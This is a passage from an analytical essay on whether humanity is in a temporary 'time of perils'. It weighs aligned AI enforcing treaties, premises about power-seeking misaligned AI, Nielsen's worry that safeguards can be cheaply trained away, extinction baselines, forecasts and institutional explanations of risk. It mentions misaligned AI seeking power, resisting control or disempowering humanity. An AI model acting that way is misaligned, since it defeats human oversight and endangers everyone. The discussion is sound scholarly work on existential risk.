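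A very capable AI could also reduce risk by making fewer mistakes than people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that such an AI would be better at recognising when a new technology needed precautions and at taking them. He therefore wants superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. Suppose that AI and nanotechnology each carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but that aligned AI would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 percent. Humanity would then have an 81 percent chance of surviving both if nanotechnology came first and an 89 percent chance if AI did.

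This argument is about the order in which technologies arrive and is not by itself a reason to hurry. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks the state risk of waiting without advanced AI is low compared with the step risk of building it.

Two of Shulman's seven developments, which the EA Forum quotes in its entry on the time of perils, matter most here: aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, and AI police that enforce treaties for billions of years. The first is plausible if aligned systems are built before misaligned ones, because they could already be guarding computers, laboratories and weapons when a hostile system appeared, and could be at least as capable as it.

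Enforcing treaties for billions of years seems less plausible, because no human institution has lasted even a tiny fraction of that time. Treaties fail when governments change, countries cannot check on each other, or a later generation forgets why the treaty existed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AI could overcome these problems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can.) People die and their successors reinterpret their aims, but an AI-run institution could store a detailed record of its aims, copy it and repair any errors. They think such an institution could last for millions of years or more if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

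Copying is a strong defence against random errors. If an institution keeps nine copies of its aims, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, a majority will be corrupted only about once in 82 million checks. But copying doesn't correct a mistake in the original, and an attacker who finds a weakness in one copy can probably exploit it in all of them. So the institution could keep its aims for a very long time, but whether that would be good depends on the aims.

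### Does the case need an intelligence explosion?

Thorstad has not yet answered this optimistic case in his main work on the time of perils. *High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. In his 2022 essay, he likewise limited his criticism to arguments for the time of perils that do not appeal to AI, which he found too weak. He has acknowledged that much of the case for reducing existential risk may end up depending on views about AI. So his objections to the arguments from wisdom, growth and space settlement could all succeed without refuting Shulman.

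Thorstad has since criticised the singularity hypothesis, including on an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. On this hypothesis, AI systems improve AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and machines soon become far more intelligent than people. He argues that the acceleration would have to last a long time for the hypothesis to hold, because a short burst would resemble the growth of the human population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a complete break with the past. He thinks that predicting one or two sudden leaps instead is harder to defend and gives up the idea that repeated self-improvement drives the process.

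Acceleration lasts only if each improvement in AI speeds up further research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 20 percent more time, they take about 26 years. AI helps with the research in both cases, but only the first leads to an intelligence explosion.

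The management scholar El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI. He wrote that attempts to produce it had brought modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and that human teams had devised every major new AI architecture since 2023. He also calculated that annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. The test scores are weak evidence, because gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100 percent.

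AI could also take over a good deal of the research without speeding it up much. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. AI would have to remove half of the working time to double the pace, and 90 percent to increase it tenfold. The work that AI does worst would therefore determine the pace. But a small speed-up at first would not rule out a large one later, since removing 90 percent of the working time instead of 80 percent would double the pace.

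Even if Thorstad is right about the singularity, Shulman's case could still hold. It requires AI that can reliably detect weapons and enforce treaties, and such AI could be developed gradually over a century. Humanity would then face its existing dangers for longer, but also have more time to learn how to align AI. The case would be weaker if AI stopped improving before it could do those things. Much of the danger from AI might disappear too, but on Ord's figures the risk from other sources would still be 7.4 percent a century.

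### Eighteen premises

Even if AI becomes capable enough to end the dangerous period, several other things must go right before it does. In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) sorted the 18 premises of the Rethink Priorities analysis into four groups.

| Group | Premises | What they claim |
|---|---|---|
| High risk now | 1–6 | Advanced AI is feasible and people will want to deploy it. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI, and some misaligned systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Other risks are significant but will not destroy humanity before aligned AI arrives. |
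| A large fall in risk | 7–11 | Aligned AI can deal with other existential risks, stop misaligned AI and remain aligned indefinitely. No bad actor ever controls it, and no unknown danger defeats it. |
| A big, good future | 12–16 | AI produces enormous value. The lives of people are good, those of animals and digital minds are not too bad, and humanity meets no aliens. |
| Moral framework | 17–18 | The value of separate lives adds up, and future lives keep most of their value however distant they are. |

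Bernard was testing whether work on existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable, and all four groups of premises matter to that question. Whether AI could end the dangerous period depends mainly on the second group. If one of the first five premises is false, AI may be less dangerous than people fear, and that gives us little reason to expect humanity to die out.

Bernard sees two ways for premise 7, on other existential risks, to be true. Future technology might not favour attackers over defenders, or AI might stop people from using weapons that do. He doubts that anyone can predict whether technology will favour attackers, and stopping people from using such weapons might require more surveillance than they would accept. Developers might also have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it aligned, which could leave it too weak to stop them. For premise 8, Bernard notes *AGI and Lock-In* suggests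 that a dominant aligned AI could withstand misaligned challengers, but he considers such claims speculative. He also asks how much freedom people would have to give up in exchange.

Premise 9, that AI stays aligned indefinitely, requires protection against both tampering and gradual drift in the system's goals. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks this is impossible. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct his argument from a podcast interview. Yampolskiy compares a guarantee of permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run for a century or more without a bug. He adds that there would be no second attempt after an existential catastrophe.

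That standard is stricter than it needs to be. A civilisation can survive bugs in its AI if it finds and repairs them before they become fatal, and several systems with different designs could check each other. But Yampolskiy is right that even a very small chance of failure matters over a long enough time. If an aligned order has a 1 percent chance per century of failing catastrophically, it will last 99 further centuries on average, which is about a hundred-thousandth of a billion years.

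Premise 10 is that nobody with bad intentions ever controls an AI that does what its controllers want. Premise 11 is that people or their AI systems will recognise every existential danger in time. New dangers might keep appearing if technology can advance without limit, and even if it can't, some future inventions may be dangerous in ways nobody has thought of.

Bernard uses a simple calculation to show how doubts about individual premises combine. If someone gives each of the 18 premises a 50 percent chance, and the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.5^18, or about 0.00038 percent. The table extends his calculation and adds the result for the five premises about the fall in risk.

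| Probability of each premise | All 18 true | Premises 7–11 true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00038% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 0.56% | 23.7% |
| 90% | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| 95% | 39.7% | 77.4% |

(For a probability of 25 percent, Bernard gives a figure that is a hundred times too high. The correct result is about one in 69 billion.)

Someone has to be at least 77 percent confident in each premise to reach a 1 percent chance that all 18 are true, and at least 88 percent confident in each to reach 10 percent. Bernard warns that these numbers are only illustrative, partly because the premises are probably correlated.

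Correlation between the premises can greatly raise the probability that they are all true. For example, there might be two equally likely kinds of world, one in which each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true and one in which each has a 10 percent chance. Someone who doesn't know which kind of world this is should give each premise a 50 percent chance. But the probability that premises 7 to 11 are all true is then 30 percent, compared with 3.1 percent if the premises were independent. For all 18 premises, the probability is 7.5 percent, almost 20,000 times the figure for independent premises.

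The five premises about the fall in risk seem correlated, since an AI able to remove one danger would probably help with others. Whether it would remain aligned is less closely tied to them, because a very capable system could still have a subtle flaw in its goals.

Some of the premises are also stronger than the optimists need. If a criminal gang briefly controlled one obedient AI, other AI systems might stop it before it did lasting harm. AI would not have to eliminate every danger, as long as it kept the total risk low. And if AI failed to end the dangerous period, something else might. If AI has a 5 percent chance of ending it and all other developments together have an independent 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.75 percent.

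These replies are stronger evidence against an extremely low probability than for a high one. Few people could defend 90 percent confidence in each of premises 7 to 11, since nobody has built an AI system that satisfies any of them. A probability of several percent for a large and lasting fall in risk seems reasonable, and someone who thinks the premises are either all true or all false could defend a much higher one.

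### Obedient AI and dangerous power

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, disputes that aligning AI would make people safe. He discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people in nearly every area and can also act in the physical world. He thinks the main danger is the power such a system would provide, whether people or machines used that power, though he does not deny that the system might escape human control.

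Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an ASI to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. Some people have wanted weapons like this. In the 1990s, the leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse, and the historian Charles Townshend writes that police found the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. But its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen worries that AI could give such groups the competence they have usually lacked.

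Developers can train their systems to refuse requests like this, but Nielsen doubts that refusal will last. Armed forces, open-source developers and people who value unrestricted inquiry will want AI that investigates the world without such limits. Others can remove the limits from an existing system. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with making pandemic agents.

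Nielsen thinks this imbalance is fundamental. Developers who want an AI to understand reality have a clear target, because they can check its answers against reality, whereas those building safeguards have to settle disputes about which knowledge is too dangerous and who should decide. He therefore expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than aligned ones and calls alignment an unstable situation.

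The risk from powerful AI can grow with the number of organisations that control it. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, even if its AI does exactly what it asks. The risk is low with one organisation, but if there are a thousand and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe within a century is 63 percent.

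Nielsen concludes that Shulman's aligned AI presents a dilemma. Either one organisation could use it to achieve what Nielsen calls totalitarian dominance, or several organisations will build ASI, some with conflicting aims. He also argues that alignment research can bring this situation closer. For example, one widely used method, training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product. ChatGPT's success then drew large sums of money into a race to build more powerful systems.

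The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that the spread of AI, which worries Nielsen, would make people safer. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analyse, he predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that the assistant will block these attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects no single group to gain a lasting decisive advantage, because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry.

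LeCun's answer is convincing when the threat is persuasion, since each person can have a separate defence and a failure harms only some people at first. It is less convincing when the threat is an engineered virus, because AI assistants cannot help much if nobody has the laboratories, vaccines and protective equipment they recommend. Koçak and colleagues find that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do.

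Nielsen's dilemma also leaves out some possibilities. Several governments could share control of an enforcement system, with none dominating the others, and use it to monitor only the largest computing centres and the suppliers of dangerous materials. Nielsen points out that people in 5000 BCE might have expected widespread destruction if they had known that individuals would have a thousand times as much destructive power. The rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers helped to prevent that outcome, but he fears that governance will not improve quickly enough this time.

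His objection shows that alignment alone would not end the dangerous period. Alignment could still be useful, and he says that he does not want uncontrolled ASI. Part of his case concerns disasters smaller than extinction, because he uses "existential risk" as shorthand for events that might kill hundreds of millions of people. Humanity could recover from many of these, but a world in which they kept happening would not have lasting safety.

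### Could lasting safety be a catastrophe?

A stable order would be one way out of Nielsen's dilemma, but a stable worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if it kept everyone alive for a billion years. The features that would help an AI-run order prevent extinction, such as its ability to defeat rivals and preserve its aims, would also make a bad one very hard to remove.

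How many orders would count as catastrophic depends on what people think humanity's potential is. Many would find a peaceful government that kept people on Earth forever acceptable, but Bernard points out that it could be an existential catastrophe for somebody who thinks most of the future's value lies in settling other worlds. He also considers a future in which people create conscious digital minds and exploit them. An AI that faithfully served its human owners might help them do so, and the resulting society could be safe for people but terrible overall.

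Extinction risk and existential risk can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose that setting up a permanent order would remove all risk of extinction but carry a 30 percent chance of tyranny, and so a 30 percent existential risk. That might still be an improvement. If existential risk would otherwise remain at 20 percent a century, humanity would have only an 11 percent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe over the next ten centuries, compared with 70 percent under the permanent order.

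People could also wait until they knew how to design a better order. If existential risk is 20 percent a century, waiting a century makes sense only if it cuts the chance of tyranny from 30 percent to below 12.5 percent. An 80 percent chance of surviving the century, multiplied by an 87.5 percent chance of then avoiding tyranny, equals the 70 percent chance of avoiding it without waiting. If the risk is 2 percent a century, cutting the chance of tyranny to just under 29 percent is enough. People who think present risk is high therefore have a reason to accept a permanent order sooner, before they know much about what it will become.

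Making very little permanent could reduce this danger. An international body could enforce a ban on weapons able to destroy humanity and leave later generations free to change everything else, much like Shulman's example of a treaty that AI systems enforce. But people would have to decide which future inventions the ban covered, and a body that could enforce its decisions on every government for billions of years could also extend the ban to other things. If people could still overrule the body, they could correct its mistakes, but they could also abolish the ban.

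## Whether technology is the main driver of the risk

A permanent ban on dangerous inventions would make humanity safe only if most of the danger comes from inventions. Most of the arguments so far have assumed that it does. One way to test this assumption is to estimate humanity's risk of extinction before it had any powerful technology and compare it with the risk today.

### The natural baseline

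*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates natural extinction risk from how long humans have survived. Survival is evidence about all natural dangers at once, including any undiscovered ones that would be missing if we added up the chances of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and other known disasters.

If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending humanity each year, then by the survival formula, humanity would have had a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, about the age of some anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia. Humanity did last that long, so the annual risk was almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in ten, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rule out rates above that with only modest confidence. The table converts their limits into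 risk per century and shows how the limits fall as the survival record gets longer.

| Record of survival | Length in years | Upper limit, modest confidence | Upper limit, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| Since the split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 430 |
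| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

The figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote, 1 in 8,700 a century, thus combines the longest record with the weaker standard of confidence. The long record is also less relevant to our own species, because the genus *Homo* survived those two million years even though several of its species died out. But other fossils suggest that the figure is about right. After correcting for gaps in the record, researchers estimate that a typical species of hominin, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, lasted about 970,000 years, which corresponds to a risk of roughly 1 in 9,700 a century.

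One objection is that only surviving species can study fossils. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, any species able to date its own remains will find that it has existed for a long time, even if nearly all species like it went extinct early.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction rates were high, species that developed science would usually have short histories. If species like ours lasted 1,000 years on average, while developing science happened at random and took a million years on average, very few species would develop it, and most of those would do so early, after about 1,000 years. Humanity's long history is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate. In this model, correcting for survivorship raises the upper limits on that rate by less than a factor of two, however long science takes to develop on average.

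The reply fails if science always takes 200,000 years to develop, because every scientific species would then have the same long record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a one in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. (They give one in 200 million, apparently by mistake.) Someone who accepts that humanity got this lucky can hardly insist that developing science early was even less likely. Archaeologists have found artwork and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have varied a great deal.

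These limits apply only to dangers that have not grown. Some may have, since a natural disease can now travel by plane and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year, modern conditions would have to make it at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps 870 times. Most of the danger would then come from those conditions.

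The fossil evidence therefore sets an upper limit on natural risk, but it doesn't show that total risk is any higher. If Ord is right that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, natural risk is at most about 4 percent of the total, even using the most cautious limit in the table. If the total were 1 in 10,000, natural risk might be most of it. Supporting the present reading of the driver claim, that technology accounts for most of today's risk, therefore requires some estimate of the risk that people create.

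### Estimates of the risk today

Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10 percent, from engineered pandemics at about 3 percent, and from unforeseen dangers at about 3 percent. He puts nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

AI makes up nearly 60 percent of Ord's total, measured as a share of cumulative risk. Nuclear war and climate change together make up about 1 percent. Most of the danger Ord attributes to technology therefore comes from inventions that do not yet exist, or exist only in early forms. The claim that technology is the main driver would hold even without AI, since the remaining 7.4 percent risk is still hundreds of times his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural risk. But the claim relies on forecasts, because the dangers people have already lived with contribute so little.

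The largest attempt to collect such forecasts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in fields such as AI and biosecurity with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate shorter-term predictions. Participants exchanged arguments for months and could earn rewards for persuading each other. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years as a catastrophe.

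| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: catastrophe | Superforecasters: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% | 8% | 4% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% | 20% | 9% |

The columns measure different events. Ord counts outcomes such as a permanent tyranny or an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which the tournament's extinction questions exclude. Even so, of the sources in the table, everyone ranks AI as the most likely to cause the worst outcomes. If Ord replaced his AI estimate with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and kept his other estimates, his total would fall from 17 percent to about 8 percent.

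Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes other than disease at about 0.004 percent, less than a hundredth of their total for extinction. So even the more sceptical group's estimates support the view that technology is now the main driver of extinction risk. Their estimates support the same view less clearly for smaller catastrophes, because they consider a natural pandemic slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity, at 1 percent against 0.8 percent. They also rank nuclear war above AI as a cause of such catastrophes.

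*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) found that the tournament's 169 participants disagreed most about AI and hardly changed their minds over months of debate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) checked the tournament's short-term questions and found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. This is only a modest reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because someone can be wrong about how soon AI will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right about whether it will kill everybody. The institute found no clear link between participants'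 short-term accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

All of these figures are judgements, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, worry that such numbers make personal intuitions look scientific. They point out that economists struggle to predict economic output even a year ahead. *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* found no single best method, and concluded that people who work on existential risk often cite badly made estimates when better ones exist.

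The numbers are still a useful record of what informed people believe and where they disagree. They also show how far wrong those people would have to be for most of the risk to be natural. But the numbers are grouped by danger, such as AI or nuclear war, and attributing a danger to technology requires a further assumption. The risk listed under "nuclear war" could equally be attributed to the weapons or to a failure of diplomacy.

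### Institutions, power and vulnerability

Several researchers argue that technology is only the means of destruction, and that the causes lie in how people organise their societies. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared in 2018, take their starting point from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, such as buildings that collapse easily. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as those buildings standing in an earthquake zone. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, halving any of them halves the risk. Liu and colleagues think that research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards and neglected vulnerability and exposure. They accept that for a few extreme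 hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet, the other two factors hardly matter.

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how much people are responsible for them. Some are part of being human, such as needing a constant supply of food. Others exist because people fail to act, or act carelessly, as when farmers around the world rely on a few staple crops. Governments create some on purpose. The United States, for example, keeps missiles ready to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, although the sensors sometimes give false alarms. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whom they quote, saw that deterrence requires some danger of this kind, since weapons with no chance of going off would not frighten anybody.

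The "boring apocalypses" of the title are slow collapses in which no single disaster would be enough to end civilisation. Historical societies often fell this way, when a modest shock hit already weak institutions. The list of dangers in the previous table therefore looks incomplete. A war might damage farming, a pandemic might follow, and distrust of governments might stop people from responding, though none of these would appear in a survey as a likely cause of extinction. But *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across a wide range of environments to cause extinction. Slow collapses leave survivors time to adapt, and no historical one came close to ending humanity.

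Cremer and Kemp ask why dangerous technologies exist. They accuse the leading writers on existential risk of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. If this belief is right, it makes sense to study each new hazard and prepare for it, but little sense to ask who is building it and why. A more sophisticated version holds that military and economic competition forces states to build whatever gives them an advantage.

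Cremer and Kemp answer with cases where people had a choice. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of weather modification, and research seems to have declined afterwards. In the early industrial revolution, water mills were more efficient and reliable than steam engines, but factory owners could put steam engines in cities, where many desperate people needed work. Neither example is very close to an invention that could decide a war, and governments lost little by giving up weather modification, which had never worked well as a weapon. Still, the examples refute the strong claim that inventions arrive in a fixed order regardless of anyone's interests.

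Luke Kemp supports the argument with historical evidence in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliath" for a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He prefers the term to "civilisation", which is a poor description of societies like Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi that flourished about a thousand years ago and whose priests sacrificed young women at elite funerals. Cahokia lost half its people within fifty years of the first signs of trouble. *The people's history of collapse*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the pattern as one in which inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient. The Cambridge research centre CSER reports that Kemp has also traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

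Kemp's best evidence concerns arms races. In 1950, nuclear weapons were the only well-known global risk. Diplomacy that began in the 1980s cut nuclear stockpiles by around 80 percent, but they are growing again, and states have started new races to build military algorithms and drones. If diplomats remove a weapon and leave the rivalry in place, Kemp expects the rivals to find another.

However, domination can't by itself explain why risk rose in the twentieth century, because hierarchy is thousands of years old, whereas the ability to destroy humanity is very recent. The Bronze Age empires were violent and unequal, and they fell within a century of each other, but they could not have destroyed the rest of humanity. Technology is the better answer for the past reading of the driver claim, which is about what changed.

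### Knowledge as protection

The opposite criticism of the driver claim is that technology and the knowledge behind it have made humanity safer. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that nature is much less hospitable to people than they tend to think. He points out that a winter night in Oxfordshire would kill him without clothes, fire or shelter, all of which people had to invent. He thinks every evil results from not knowing enough. More than 99 percent of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and none of them had the technology to divert an asteroid.

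Deutsch also gives a reason to distrust pessimistic forecasts. People can often foresee a problem, but they can't foresee the knowledge that will solve it, because foreseeing that knowledge would mean already having it. So a list of coming dangers will look longer than a list of coming solutions, even if the solutions arrive in time. The forecasters in the tournament may have made this mistake, though they were free to allow for inventions they couldn't describe.

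In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker adds that building a powerful technology takes a large network of people who share equipment and expertise, rather than a lone genius. As the network grows, so does the chance that a member will object or inform the authorities. Pinker takes nuclear war and climate change seriously, but he considers many other doom scenarios fanciful and thinks people overestimate the risk of disasters they can vividly imagine.

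This is a strong case about human welfare but a weaker one about existential risk. Natural risk has always been small in any one century, so eliminating all of it would remove only about a 1 in 8,700 chance of extinction per century. Technology has made people safer overall only if it has added less risk than the natural risk it has removed. The superforecasters' estimate of total risk is far too high for that, and Ord's is higher still. Deutsch and Pinker would reject those estimates, so the disagreement is again about how far to trust the estimates. The comparison changes over very long periods because natural risk accumulates, which is why Ord considers technology essential. At 1 in 8,700 per century, humanity would have about a two in three chance of dying out from natural causes within a million years.

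Deutsch also uses "knowledge" to cover much more than technology, including methods of counting votes and traditions that let scientists criticise their superiors. If institutions like these are what protect people, his view is compatible with the claim that powerful technology is dangerous without them. It conflicts instead with the claim that more technical power makes the world more dangerous even when people understand more about how to govern it.

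### The same weapons under different politics

Nuclear weapons allow a clearer comparison, because people have lived with them under very different political relations.

| | Hostile relations | Friendly relations |
|---|---|---|
| **No nuclear weapons** | Britain and Germany in 1939 | Norway and Sweden today |
| **Nuclear weapons** | United States and Soviet Union in 1962 | Britain and France today |

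Only the United States and the Soviet Union could have caused an existential catastrophe by fighting each other. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's people, but it could not have killed everyone. Britain and France each have enough nuclear warheads to devastate the other, but almost no one worries that they will. The political scientist Alexander Wendt similarly observed in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

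Relations between countries can also change the danger quickly. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, Kennedy's odds would make the extinction risk in 1962 more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. A year later the United States and the Soviet Union had more warheads and no important new protective technology, but they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

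Whether weapons or hostility was the main driver of the risk in 1962 depends on the year used for comparison. The great powers were at least as hostile in 1939, so the difference from that year was the bomb. The bombs were still there in 1963, so the difference from that year was the Cuban missile crisis. Historians explaining why the twentieth century became so dangerous will emphasise technology, while diplomats dealing with existing arsenals will emphasise politics.

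The risk also cannot be divided into a share due to technology and a share due to other causes. Suppose that weapons become ten times as destructive and relations ten times as hostile. If the risk is proportional to each, it rises a hundredfold. Undoing either change alone would then remove 90 percent of the risk. The two shares add up to 180 percent because the effect of each change depends on the other.

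"Main driver" is still a useful term if it means what would have to change for the danger to go away. For nuclear war, a change in politics would nearly be enough. Knowing how fission works is harmless if no state wants a bomb. South Africa dismantled its six weapons around 1990, as its government prepared to give up apartheid and its conflicts with neighbouring states wound down.

Engineered pathogens are harder to control through politics, because good relations between governments do not stop a laboratory accident or a small group of murderers. Torres (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, suggests that a peaceful population could live safely with widely available dangerous technology, but also shows why peacefulness might not be enough to prevent a catastrophic mistake. If about 460 people could each press a button that would destroy civilisation, and each had a 1 percent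 chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance of collapse within the decade would be 99 percent. Institutions would then have to keep people away from the button, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

Part of the danger from AI would remain even in a world without rivalry or crime. If nobody knows how to align a very capable system, even a single well-meaning government could fail to make it safe. Cremer and Kemp would answer that such a government could decide not to build the system. They criticise Ord for recommending research on aligned AI when he could have recommended a moratorium or asked citizens what they wanted. That is a fair reply to the claim that people must face the danger, but it doesn't show that better institutions would make the system safe to build.

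Liu and colleagues describe how advanced AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal the hidden missiles that a country relies on to deter attack. The technology makes all of these possible, and the people who control it influence which ones happen.

Technology therefore seems to be the best single explanation of why risk rose, and most of today's risk could not exist without it. Institutions have more influence over how dangerous a given technology is, at least for weapons that only governments can build. Since AI makes up more than half of Ord's total risk estimate, which explanation matters more depends heavily on whether the danger from AI comes mainly from people choosing to use it or from accidents that could happen to anyone.

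### What each explanation implies for a later fall in risk

If risk simply grows with technological power, it will keep rising until people stop gaining power or invent adequate protection. Better relations between states would then reduce the risk somewhat but could not end the time of perils.

Under the institutional explanation, risk can fall much sooner, without any slowdown in technology. The nuclear case shows that this can happen within a year. But political change can also bring the danger back. Kemp calculates that states have lasted 326 years on average, and the largest empires only 155. Suppose that 326 years of peace are followed by 50 years of hostility, that the risk during hostility is Thorstad's 20 percent per century (a hazard rate of 0.223), and that this cycle repeats. Even if the peaceful years are perfectly safe, the average risk is then about 3 percent per century, and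 humanity has only a one in three chance of surviving ten cycles.

Reform would lastingly reduce risk only if it removed whatever keeps bringing rivalry back. According to Penguin's summary of *Goliath’s Curse* (2025), the choice is to learn to control Goliath democratically or risk a collapse that may be the last. Democratic control might make rivalry less common by making it harder for leaders to start dangerous projects in secret. But democracies have built nuclear weapons, and the United States developed its first ones without telling its voters. Five thousand years of hierarchy also give reason to doubt that any reform will last the millions of years that the strongest versions of the time-of-perils view require.

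If Deutsch and Pinker are right, the growth of knowledge should make humanity steadily safer, and the greater danger would be a society that stopped learning. This is a reason to expect low risk later, but it also undermines the claim that risk is unusually high now, at least for those who share Pinker's doubts about the more exotic scenarios. They can be optimistic about the future without believing in a time of perils.

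### What evidence would help

We can't compare civilisations that destroyed themselves with ones that did not, so we have to study smaller events, and close calls are among the most informative. Kemp counts at least a dozen occasions on which the world came close to nuclear war. If they cluster in periods of hostility, regardless of how many warheads existed, that supports the institutional explanation. The Cuban crisis fits this pattern, but a false alarm in January 1995 does not. Russia's relations with the United States were better than they had been for decades when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile and alerted President Yeltsin, who had to consider whether to retaliate. Having weapons still on alert was enough to create some danger despite the improved relations.

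Bans are another test. If states reliably give up weapons that would be very useful to them, then technology does not determine what they do. The record is mixed. South Africa kept its promise to disarm, but the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that prohibited it. A treaty on AI would provide much better evidence than the ban on weather modification, because states would be more tempted to cheat.

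Researchers could also compare accidents in places that use the same technology under different rules. If well-run biological laboratories have far fewer dangerous accidents than badly run ones doing similar work, institutions can control much of the risk. If the rates are similar, the risk comes from the work itself. For AI, the most useful comparison would be between developers racing a competitor and developers with no competitor and plenty of time. If the unhurried developers still produced systems that resist control, a more cooperative world would have more time to solve that problem, but it would not be safe until it had solved it.

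## Whether faster technological progress raises or lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually lowers existential risk in the long run, even if technology created the risk. At a conference in January 2025, they disputed the inference that if technology is the main source of existential risk, slowing it down would make humanity safer. Cumulative risk depends on how dangerous each stage of technology is and how many years humanity spends there. The claim that technology drives existential risk concerns only how dangerous the stages are.

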